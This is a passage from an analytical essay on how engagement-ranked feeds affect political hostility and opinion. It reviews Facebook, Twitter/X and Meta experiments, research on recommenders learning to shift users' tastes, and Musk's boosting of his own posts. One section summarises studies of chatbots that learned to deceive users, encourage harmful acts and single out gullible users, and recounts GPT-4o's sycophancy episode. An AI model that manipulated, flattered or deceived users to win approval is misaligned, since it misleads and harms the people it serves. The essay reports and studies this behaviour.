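The order of posts in a feed could change what readers see, how they feel about their political opponents, and what they believe or do. Each of these effects can occur without the others. A feed can fill up with insults without making its readers more hostile, and readers can become more hostile without changing their minds about any policy. People who argue about social media often overlook this and take evidence of one effect as evidence of the others. Researchers use the term "affective polarisation" for dislike of the other side's supporters, to distinguish it from disagreement about policy. They often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

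### What engagement ranking favours

Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed is unusually well documented because the leaked papers include the weights used to score posts, which *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction such as "angry" or "love" was worth five, and a significant comment was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. With equal multipliers, a post that Facebook expected to draw four significant comments (120 points) scored higher than one expected to draw 100 likes.

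Facebook chose the weights in a hurry. CNN Business quotes a question in an internal note about how the company could use "rigorous research and science" to set them in little more than a month. A spokeswoman replied that Facebook had done significant research and tested several versions before the launch.

Publishers soon noticed that the new formula rewarded posts that provoked arguments. The Wall Street Journal (2021) described an email to Facebook from BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, about a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed had trouble finding an audience for its articles about animals and self-care.

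Facebook's own researchers also found that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage, and that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", according to Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021). In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news, Nieman Lab (2021) reports. By September 2020 Facebook had cut the value of an emoji reaction to between zero and two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

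Facebook responded publicly that America's divisions are older than its 2018 algorithm changes, as Fox Business reported in *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Facebook made Americans hate each other, which the documents don't establish, but it doesn't address the charge that Facebook rewarded angry posts.

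Misinformation draws a lot of engagement too. Edelson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Engagement with U.S. (Mis)Information News Sources on Facebook*, collected 7.5 million posts that 2,551 American news publishers made around the 2020 election. Overall, posts from publishers with a reputation for misinformation drew six times as much engagement as other posts, and their median post drew more engagement in every political group from far left to far right. But when the researchers allowed for each publisher's number of followers, misinformation publishers did worse than others in the centre and on the moderate left.

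Facebook objected to an earlier analysis by Laura Edelson's team, saying that engagement isn't the same as how many people see a post, according to an interview published by GPB. The objection is fair, because Facebook's data tool didn't include how often each post had been shown. Suppose a false story gets 600 reactions from 10,000 viewers, and an accurate one gets 100 reactions from 50,000. The false story has six times the engagement, but the accurate one has reached five times as many people. Edelson's team therefore identified the kind of post that an engagement formula tends to promote, but could not measure how many more people saw such posts because of the formula.

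Twitter's researchers were able to measure reach directly. When Twitter introduced ranked feeds in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on a feed that showed the newest posts first. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with users who had ranked feeds. They looked at who saw tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020, and calculated

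amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw the tweets ÷ share of newest-first users who saw them) − 1

An amplification of 100% means that ranking doubled the audience. In six of the seven countries, ranking helped the largest mainstream party of the right more than its rival on the left. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals) and Britain (176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour). In Germany there was no significant difference. Parties of the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones, although many people fear the opposite.

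But when the researchers looked at politicians one by one, party made no significant difference. Both results can be true because audiences overlap. If ranking brings two politicians 1,000 extra readers each, their party gains 2,000 readers if these are different people, but only 1,000 if they are the same. Huszár and colleagues didn't establish why the right gained more. They think they probably underestimated the effects of ranking, because users with newest-first feeds still saw tweets shared by people with ranked feeds.

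### What users say they want

A defender of engagement ranking could say that people get angry posts because they like them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the person followed, shuffled them, and asked the person about each one. The table gives the differences between the two sets in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

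| Tweets in the ranked feed, compared with the newest-first feed | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| How the reader felt about the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets (all subjects) | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets (politics only) | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, but they preferred the political tweets in the newest-first feed. For politics, the ranking favored tweets that people reacted to over those they said they wanted, which is good evidence against treating engagement as a record of people's wishes. The study is weaker evidence of lasting hostility, because the researchers asked readers how they felt immediately after each tweet.

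Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Asking people what they want may therefore make their feeds more pleasant but also more one-sided. However, the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, whereas a platform could search millions for polite posts by the other side.

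### Facebook's voting and emotion experiments

These audits compare feeds. In two well-known early experiments, Facebook tested whether altering a feed changes the people who read it.

On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American users a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had already clicked a button saying they had voted. Robert Bond and colleagues used public voting records to compare these users' turnout with a control group's. In 2012 they estimated that the reminder had brought about 60,000 people to the polls directly and another 280,000 through the influence of friends. A reminder without the friends' pictures had no detectable effect on turnout.

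The second experiment, on emotion, involved 689,003 people. For a week in January 2012, Facebook withheld some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Adam Kramer and colleagues reported in 2014 that the users' own language shifted in the same direction as their feeds. The shift was tiny, at about one fewer positive word in every 1,000 for people who saw fewer positive posts, and someone who writes fewer cheerful words isn't necessarily less cheerful. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* recalls the strong criticism that followed, especially because Facebook had not told the users or asked for their consent. It adds that no major platform is known to have admitted to a similar manipulation since.

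Both experiments support Zuboff's claim that a platform can change behaviour without people noticing. Neither measured hostility to political opponents or changes in opinion.

### The 2020 election experiments

The next large experiments did measure these outcomes, and with the users' consent. During the 2020 American election, academics and Meta's researchers altered the feeds of volunteers on Facebook and Instagram for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced some users' ranked feeds with newest-first ones. University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* gives these figures for Facebook, with the last column calculated from the others:

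| Content | Share of feeds on average | Change with newest-first | Resulting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 13.5% | +15.2% | 15.6% |
| Posts from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 4.4% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.2% | −43% | 1.8% |

Participants with newest-first feeds also spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and Instagram than those with ranked feeds. They used the platforms 37% more than the average American user, compared with 73% more for the ranked-feed group.

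Ranking held people's attention, as everyone in this dispute would expect. It also increased incivility, but it reduced the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, which fits badly with Zuboff's account of epistemic chaos. The same figures suggest that most people saw little false news, since only about one post in 40 came from an untrustworthy source. But exposure was uneven, and 97% of the widely shared political news links that fact-checkers rated false had more conservative viewers than liberal ones.

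None of these changes in what people saw significantly altered affective polarisation, disagreement about issues, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Two related experiments had similar results. In one, researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that people also saw less misinformation and uncivil content, but their attitudes did not measurably change.

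The other experiment, which involved about 23,000 Facebook users according to Princeton SPIA (2023), removed all reshared posts. Political news fell by more than half as a share of the feed, and content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%. Polarisation stayed the same, but participants learned less about the news, because reshares had included reliable reporting as well as unreliable content. Facebook's researchers were right that harmful content is common among reshares, but removing all reshares would also leave users less well informed.

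### The emergency ranking changes

Facebook changed its ranked feed during these experiments. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that Guess and colleagues failed to report 63 emergency changes that Facebook made around the election. The company designed them to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. In a memo, Facebook called these "break glass" measures a response to unusual signals and noted that it had spoken publicly about them.

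Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta and found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. For a rough calculation, suppose the emergency changes caused the whole fall and didn't affect newest-first feeds. If the ordinary ranked feed contained 100 untrustworthy posts, the emergency version would have contained 76, and the newest-first feed, with 68.8% more than that, would have contained 128. The newest-first feed would still have contained more untrustworthy posts than the ordinary ranked one, but 28% more instead of 69%. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of false claims about the election could have hidden part of the emergency changes' effect.

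Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that replacing the ranked feed with some other system might have produced different results, but that caveat doesn't cover changes to the ranked feed itself during the experiment. The overlap also limits what their finding on attitudes can show, because they compared newest-first feeds with a ranked feed that was probably milder than usual. The ordinary ranked feed might or might not have had a larger effect on people.

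### Switching X's ranking on and off

All the participants in the 2020 experiment already used ranked feeds, so it tested the effect of removing ranking. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the effect of adding it. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or newest-first, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the newest-first feed before the experiment.

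Among that quarter, people who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on several current issues. 25.2% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. They were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Their party loyalties and feelings about the other party did not measurably change.

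Among users who started with the ranked feed, switching to newest-first had no comparable effect. The researchers attribute this to people keeping the accounts they find through ranking. The ranked feed contained more posts by political activists than the newest-first feed and less than half as many from news outlets. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a newest-first feed. By the end of the experiment, these users' newest-first feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

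The ranked feed was not overwhelmingly conservative. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of it, compared with 14.6% of the newest-first feed, and liberal posts were still almost twice as common, at 33%. (Whether X's owner, Elon Musk, intended the tilt is a separate question, which "Whether owners steer content deliberately" takes up.)

This experiment is the best evidence that a working ranking system can change political opinions, but its most important result comes from only about 1,200 people. They had chosen a newest-first feed before the experiment, so they may react to ranking differently from other people. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences, but they could not adjust for traits such as a wish to be in control. The people whose opinions changed seem to have been mainly Republicans and independents.

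### Changing the feed from outside

Other researchers have designed their own ranking systems instead of testing a platform's. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that reordered users' X feeds before they saw them. *Science* published the work in 2025. An AI model checked political posts for eight signs of partisan hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged posts with at least four. Flagged posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the researchers changed the feeds.

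The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with the altered feed in place for the last seven, and 1,256 people completed it. Those who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-degree thermometer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees cooler than theirs. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. People who saw fewer flagged posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but this difference was gone by the final survey. How much people used X did not change significantly.

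Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, did a longer and larger test of the same idea. They assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative systems, which ran on Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. One system moved up posts that showed curiosity or compassion and moved down insults and outrage. Another added stories from 95 credible news sources with varied political leanings.

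Taken together, the five systems narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. In the United States this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year, so the reduction equals roughly two and a half years of growth. Part of the reduction came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party. The systems had no significant effect on empathy for opponents, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news, even among people who received extra news stories.

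The alternative systems reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. A less hostile feed therefore doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform, which weakens the idea that engagement and public harm must go together. However, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly because of the system that added news and one that showed posts challenging stereotypes about each party.

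### Why the results differ

A newest-first feed changes many things at once, and the effects may offset each other. In 2020 it showed people fewer insults but more politics and more unreliable sources. Piccardi and colleagues changed people's exposure to one kind of hostile post and left the rest of the feed mostly alone, so they had a better chance of detecting what such posts do. Their participants also saw more political content. Posts about politics or social issues made up 32% of what they saw on X, against 13.5% on Facebook in 2020, though Piccardi and colleagues had excluded people who saw hardly any such posts.

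Some outcomes are also harder to change than others. People may form their feelings about a party over decades, while their views of a recent criminal investigation may depend on what they read last week. This could explain why Gauthier and colleagues found changes in opinion without changes in hostility. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* describes an internal Facebook study in which large changes to ranking did not affect users' general sense of well-being. Facebook's researchers concluded that they should ask about specific experiences instead.

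A short trial may understate a ranked feed's influence by missing slow effects, or overstate it by catching effects that soon fade, as the changes in anger did on X. The six-month experiment suggests that a small reduction in hostility can last at least as long as the altered feed does. But even a long trial of switching off a ranking system will underestimate its effect if people keep following accounts they found through it.

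Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether can't isolate the effect of ranking, because those people also lose the accounts they follow and everything else on the platform. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes a later one, in which 19,857 Facebook users took part in a test of leaving the site for six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the result did not meet the standard of evidence the researchers had set in advance.

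A more basic limit is that all the feed experiments changed what some people read but not what everyone else wrote. In a hypothetical case, 10% of posts would be hostile if no platform ranked by engagement. With ranking, writers learn that hostile posts get more engagement, so 20% of posts become hostile, and ranking raises their share of the feed to 30%. An experiment that moves a few users to newest-first feeds will compare 30% with 20% and find a ten-point difference. The full effect of ranking is 20 points, but the experiment misses half of it because both groups read posts by the same writers. The European parties described this kind of change when they told Facebook that they had become more negative after 2018. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, though, and ranking could also improve what people write if it rewarded better posts.

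Finally, researchers have to either depend on a company or work with fewer people and less data. Michael Wagner, the independent observer of the 2020 project, called its studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence, Iyer reports. Without a company's help, Stray and colleagues could alter feeds only on desktop computers, although most people use social media on their phones, and they received just 3,739 responses to their last survey. Outsiders also may not know when a platform changes its ranking during their experiment. The section "Remedies and the diagnosis behind each" discusses what the law could do about access to data.

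### Small effects across millions of people

Facebook's voting reminder directly brought out only about one extra voter for every 1,000 people who saw it. A ranking system with similarly small effects could still decide a close election. In a state with five million voters, three million of whom use a platform, a ranking change that led one user in 500 to switch candidates would change 6,000 votes. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so if all 6,000 people switched in the same direction, the margin would shift by 12,000 votes, enough to turn a 10,000-vote loss into a 2,000-vote win.

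The calculation assumes that the feed moves voters in the same direction. If 3,000 people switch each way, the result stays the same. Engagement ranking may often work like this, since it tends to give each side more of what that side reacts to. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranking promoted activists from the reader's own side more strongly, whichever side that was. A ranking system that consistently favours one party is a greater danger to an election than one that makes everybody angrier.

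A large audience also makes an uncertain estimate more important without making it more precise. If an experiment puts the effect on turnout at 0.1 percentage points, give or take 0.3, then among 100 million users, turnout may have risen by as many as 400,000 voters or fallen by as many as 200,000. For the same reason, the null results of 2020 can't prove that ranking had no effect on the election, and critics can't cite the size of Facebook's audience as evidence of a hidden effect.

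Changes in attitude scores can't be added up across people the way votes can. The alternative feeds that Stray and colleagues tested reduced their index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. If hostility follows a bell curve and everyone moves by that amount, the share of people above the original cutoff for the most hostile 20% falls to about 19.25%. Among 100 million users, 750,000 people would cross the cutoff. But the cutoff is arbitrary, and each of them would have moved only slightly. The calculation doesn't show whether any of them would treat a neighbour differently or vote differently, and the experiment found no significant change in support for partisan violence.

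## Whether engagement-trained systems learn to change their users

In Zuboff's account of economies of action, people at the companies discover that shaping behaviour is the surest way to predict it. Computer scientists make a similar claim that doesn't require anyone to discover or intend this. If a company trains software to maximise engagement over several weeks, the training may favour recommendations that change a user's tastes, because users with some tastes engage more than others.

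Suppose a platform shows a user one video in each of two periods, and the reward is her chance of clicking.

| What the platform shows | Now | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she already likes | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Something else, which she comes to like | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

A system that counts only present clicks serves her existing taste, while one that counts both periods equally changes it. Changing her taste is the better choice whenever a later click counts for more than two-thirds of a present one. The advantage grows with the number of periods. Over ten periods, serving her existing taste yields 6.0 and changing it yields 8.5.

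The software can arrive at the second row without any concept of users' tastes. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. If users who saw certain videos early on clicked more later, the program will show those videos more often.

### Russell's claim

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made this worry widely known in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that software built to maximise clicks does better by changing people until their clicks are easier to predict than by learning what they like, and that people with extreme political views are more predictable. He thought this was already happening, and listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

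The two-period example supports the first half of this argument, that the incentive to change users exists. Predictability alone isn't enough, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable and earns the platform nothing. It is harder to show that systems learn to act on the incentive. If extreme posts get clicks today, a system that optimizes only for immediate clicks will show them too, so you can't tell from a feed full of extreme posts whether the system has learned to make people extreme.

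Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) propose a better test in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. A system exploits "user tampering" if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations did not affect people's later tastes.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also built a small simulation in which a program recommended 30 political articles to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking on either of the others. Drawing on research into polarisation, they added a rule that articles from the opposing side strengthen partisans' preference for articles from their own. The program spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out a user's politics. In the second quarter it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing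 articles, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half it collected their clicks on left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrist users, whose tastes it could not change, what they already liked.

The program therefore gave up clicks early to gain more later, but the researchers had built in the opportunity to do this, and it brought few extra clicks. A crude alternative, which recommended the first ten articles at random and then kept to the source that had done best, got about as many. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it alarming that training kept producing the harmful strategy when a mostly harmless one was nearly as good. The similar results also suggest that a company might be able to rule out the harmful strategy without losing many clicks.

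### Hidden incentives

Rewarding the software only for the next click may not stop it from learning to change its users, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would improve the system's performance, and "revealed" if the training method would teach that behaviour. Rewarding only the next click hides the incentive to change users, but a change in the training method can reveal it.

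They demonstrated this with a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a point in the next round, so a program rewarded only for the current round should never cooperate. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never did. They then added a procedure that trains many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Cooperation often became common, because programs that had cooperated earlier now had higher scores, and the procedure copied them.

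Next they simulated a news site. Showing a reader an article increased her interest in its subject, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often while others drifted away. A program could improve its predictions by learning about its readers or by ending up with readers who were easier to predict. With the copying procedure, accuracy rose faster, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. The simulation's rules made some of this change inevitable, and the procedure added to it only among programs that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. The problem may therefore get worse as systems improve.

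Platforms' A/B tests follow a similar procedure, though Krueger and colleagues did not study them. Suppose engineers train two versions of a feed to predict only the next click, test both for a month, and keep the one with more engagement. If one version has changed its users in a way that increases engagement, the engineers will tend to keep it, and they may never learn why it did better.

Krueger and colleagues proposed moving programs between groups of users so often that no program benefits from its own influence on them. This worked in the game but not on the simulated news site.

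### Penalising changes in taste

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, tried to measure recommenders' influence on users directly (2022). They train a model on records of what a platform showed people and what they chose, so that it can infer people's tastes and predict how those tastes will change. They then use the model to simulate how a new recommender would affect users before anyone launches it.

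They then compare the predicted tastes with two they consider relatively safe: the tastes users started with, and those they would have developed if the platform had recommended things at random. The penalised system maximises

score = value to the user's current tastes + value to her original tastes + value to her tastes after random recommendations

A recommendation that pleases only the person the system has created therefore scores poorly. The table shows the results for simulated users.

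| Tastes used to judge the recommendations | System counting only the present | System counting the future | System counting the future, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the system that considered future engagement performed best when judged by users' current tastes, but what it showed them had no value when judged by their original tastes. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by 30%. The researchers describe the loss as slight, though a company that sells advertising would probably consider it significant. Engagement was only about 8% lower than under the system that considered only the present.

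These figures come from a simulation. The researchers gave its users tastes that drift towards whatever is easiest to satisfy, and made users with certain tastes more predictable so that there was something to exploit. Random recommendations are also an odd stand-in for life without a platform, as the researchers partly acknowledge. They wrote in 2022 that the extent of such manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured".

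### Which changes are illegitimate

The same numbers in the two-period example could apply to a user who comes to love opera or to one who comes to believe in conspiracy theories, though most people would object only to the second change.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers which of a user's tastes a system should serve, using the example of Bob, who hates conspiracy videos but would love them if he saw enough. If the system maximises his total moment-to-moment satisfaction over a long enough period, it will convert him, because his later pleasure outweighs his early disgust. If it goes by his original tastes, it will leave him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he joins, the same rule will keep him one, even if he later has doubts. Going by his final tastes is worse, because the system can then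 change him until he approves of whatever it did.

Serving people's original tastes doesn't always protect them from unwanted change either. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. A system that served his original ambition would push him to become one anyway.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either rewards influence people may not want or is too cautious to be useful. Their own proposal allows influence only if every version of the person that could result would be at least as well off as without the system, which in Bob's case means the system can do nothing.

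Zuboff's right to the future tense has the same problem, because it leaves open which of a person's successive selves should decide. Her emphasis on whether people are aware of an influence avoids the question, since it concerns how the change came about. This test would distinguish a friend's enthusiasm for opera from a hidden attempt to make someone click more. But few users know why a ranked feed shows them what it does, so the feed would fail her test even when it led them to opera.

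### How far ahead recommenders look

Training a system to consider future engagement can also protect users. Clickbait attracts clicks but erodes trust over time, so a system that considers only immediate engagement will favour it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. According to Kasirzadeh and Evans, Facebook has also used reinforcement learning.

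Optimizing for the long term is difficult in practice, though. *RecoMind* (2025) calls the move to reinforcement learning "costly, risky, and resource-intensive" for existing industrial systems, and aims to improve only what happens within a single visit. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's approach. Return visits are a slow and noisy signal, and it is hard to tell which recommendation led to one. Pinterest therefore looks for behaviour during a visit that tends to precede a return, such as saving a picture, and adds a prediction of that behaviour to the weighted sum that ranks the feed.

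One of these rewards counts the downloads and screenshots a user makes between a recommendation and the end of the visit. Using it increased visits with at least one meaningful action by 0.24% among core users and 0.48% among others. A reward like this does not directly favour changes in taste that take a month. But Pinterest's staff choose between versions using experiments that last three or four weeks, and those experiments could favour versions that change users' tastes more slowly.

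Another Pinterest reward targets users' interests more directly, by doubling the weight of training examples in which someone engaged with a picture unlike anything in her established interests. In a live test, the share of weekly users with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18%. Pinterest's staff deliberately chose to reward the software for expanding what people want because the company expected those people to return more often, though broadening their interests sounds more benign than drawing them into conspiracy theories.

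These users' tastes may not have changed at all. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) points out that a system that seldom shows someone a subject learns little about whether she likes it. Temporarily showing her more of it can reveal a taste she already had, and her engagement may stay higher afterwards because the feed now suits her better. An outsider who sees only her clicks can't easily tell this from a change of taste.

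Audits of deployed platforms have not settled the question. In *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) call the evidence for filter bubbles, echo chambers and rabbit holes mixed, and complain that nearly every paper defines them differently. The 2023 experiment on X found that a ranked feed changed some users' opinions and the accounts they followed, but it did not show whether X's software had learned to do this because changed users are more profitable. To test that, researchers would need the company's help to compare the feed with one trained to ignore its effects on later tastes. None of the feed experiments described earlier made this comparison. Russell was right that the incentive exists, but his claim that platforms' software already follows it remains unproven. Showing people whatever they will click on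 now explains much of the same behaviour.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which creates a similar incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The chatbot learned to respond to failures of a booking tool by saying that the booking had gone through or by talking the user out of the trip. It also learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence and who rated encouragement highly.

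The closest parallel to the two-period example involved users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking. If they did it, the simulation gave them a pleasant experience, and they rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. The researchers acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

Most people would not reward a chatbot for bad advice, so the researchers ran a version in which only 2% of users did. The chatbot learned to identify those users and behave normally with everyone else. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and abusive language. However, other AI models played the users, and the researchers had written signs of gullibility into the descriptions of the vulnerable ones, so real people may be harder to tell apart.

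A milder problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but a small A/B test suggested that users liked it, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test specifically for flattery. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

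This is good evidence that training on approval can produce behaviour the developer didn't intend, and that an A/B test can count that behaviour as an improvement. It is weaker evidence that these systems change people, because most users who enjoy flattery already enjoyed it before they used a chatbot.

The causes are still uncertain. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls the earlier evidence mostly observational and says it often fails to separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the method used to maximise it. Flattery also continued after the update was withdrawn. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 on 30 tasks and found that, on average, the chatbots flattered users. A comparison with other models showed no substantial trend towards more flattery over time.

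OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and, to prevent a repeat, would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should discourage flattery if people tire of it or regret the decisions it led to. But a chatbot trained on how satisfied people are months later can also earn a higher score by changing what satisfies them.

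## Whether owners steer content deliberately

A feed can favour certain opinions because the platform's owner chose them, or because a system trained for engagement ended up promoting them without anyone choosing them. People often take evidence of one as evidence of the other, since both work through the same feed. But an owner can favour chosen content without the predictions about each user that ranking for profit depends on.

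Suppose the best post for a user scores 0.65, and the owner's latest post, which hardly interests her, scores 0.002. If engineers multiply the owner's scores by 1,000, his post scores 2.0 and appears first. Adding a large fixed bonus to his score would have the same effect, even if the platform had no record of what anyone liked.

Zuboff's theory helps explain why a platform has a large audience and why it rewards anger. It doesn't explain the owner's power to steer content deliberately, which newspaper proprietors had long before anyone collected data on clicks. A ban on collecting data would do less to reduce a platform's influence if more of that influence comes from its owner's choices.

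It is hard to tell from outside whether an owner tilted a platform's content deliberately. Twitter's ranking already helped the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries in 2020, two years before Elon Musk bought the company, so a conservative tilt under Musk is little evidence that he steered it. The best evidence of deliberate steering is an admission by the owner or the company, followed by a document such as code or an internal record. An audit of what users see is weaker because it can establish a tilt but seldom its cause. An inference from timing or motive is the weakest evidence.

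### Musk's own posts

In February 2023 Musk and President Biden both tweeted support for the Philadelphia Eagles in the Super Bowl. Biden's tweet got nearly 29 million views and Musk's about 9.1 million. According to Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which draws on interviews and internal documents, Musk then flew back to demand an explanation, his deputies told the engineers that their jobs depended on a fix, and about 80 people worked on it. By Monday afternoon the system was multiplying the scores of Musk's tweets by 1,000. The engineers also exempted him from the rule that stops one account from flooding the feed.

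A fault may have reduced the reach of Musk's tweets, which by some internal estimates appeared only about half as often as the normal rules implied. Repairing it would have meant applying the normal rules to his account, but the engineers suspended those rules for him instead.

Musk responded with a picture of a woman labelled "Elon's tweets" force-feeding a bottle of milk to another labelled "Twitter". He also promised "adjustments". Platformer reported that the multiplier then fell below 1,000 but stayed in place. Musk's joke comes close to an admission, and the evidence is documentary, though secondhand.

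An audit by Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, supports it. They reanalysed feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected from Twitter users between 11 and 27 February 2023, a period that includes the days of the boost. In a politically balanced group of 376 people, Musk appeared in the newest-first feeds of 94 and the ranked feeds of 179. The president's account, the next most visible, appeared in 74 newest-first feeds and 68 ranked ones. The researchers don't claim to have shown cause and effect, and ordinary ranking might also have spread the posts of such a famous account. Still, no other account gained even half as many viewers in the ranked feeds.

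In March 2023, Twitter published part of its ranking code, which contained a label, "author_is_elon", alongside labels for Democrats and Republicans. Musk said he hadn't known about the labels and that dividing people by party "makes no sense", according to Fortune (2023). Engineers can use such labels to track what happens to a group's posts without changing how those posts rank. However, CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, pointed out that Twitter fed measurements of Musk's personal experience into the system it used to test new features. Musk had recently fired a senior engineer who told him that public interest in him was declining. Engineers who remember that firing may drop a change if they see it would shrink Musk's audience, even without an order from him.

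### X in the 2024 election

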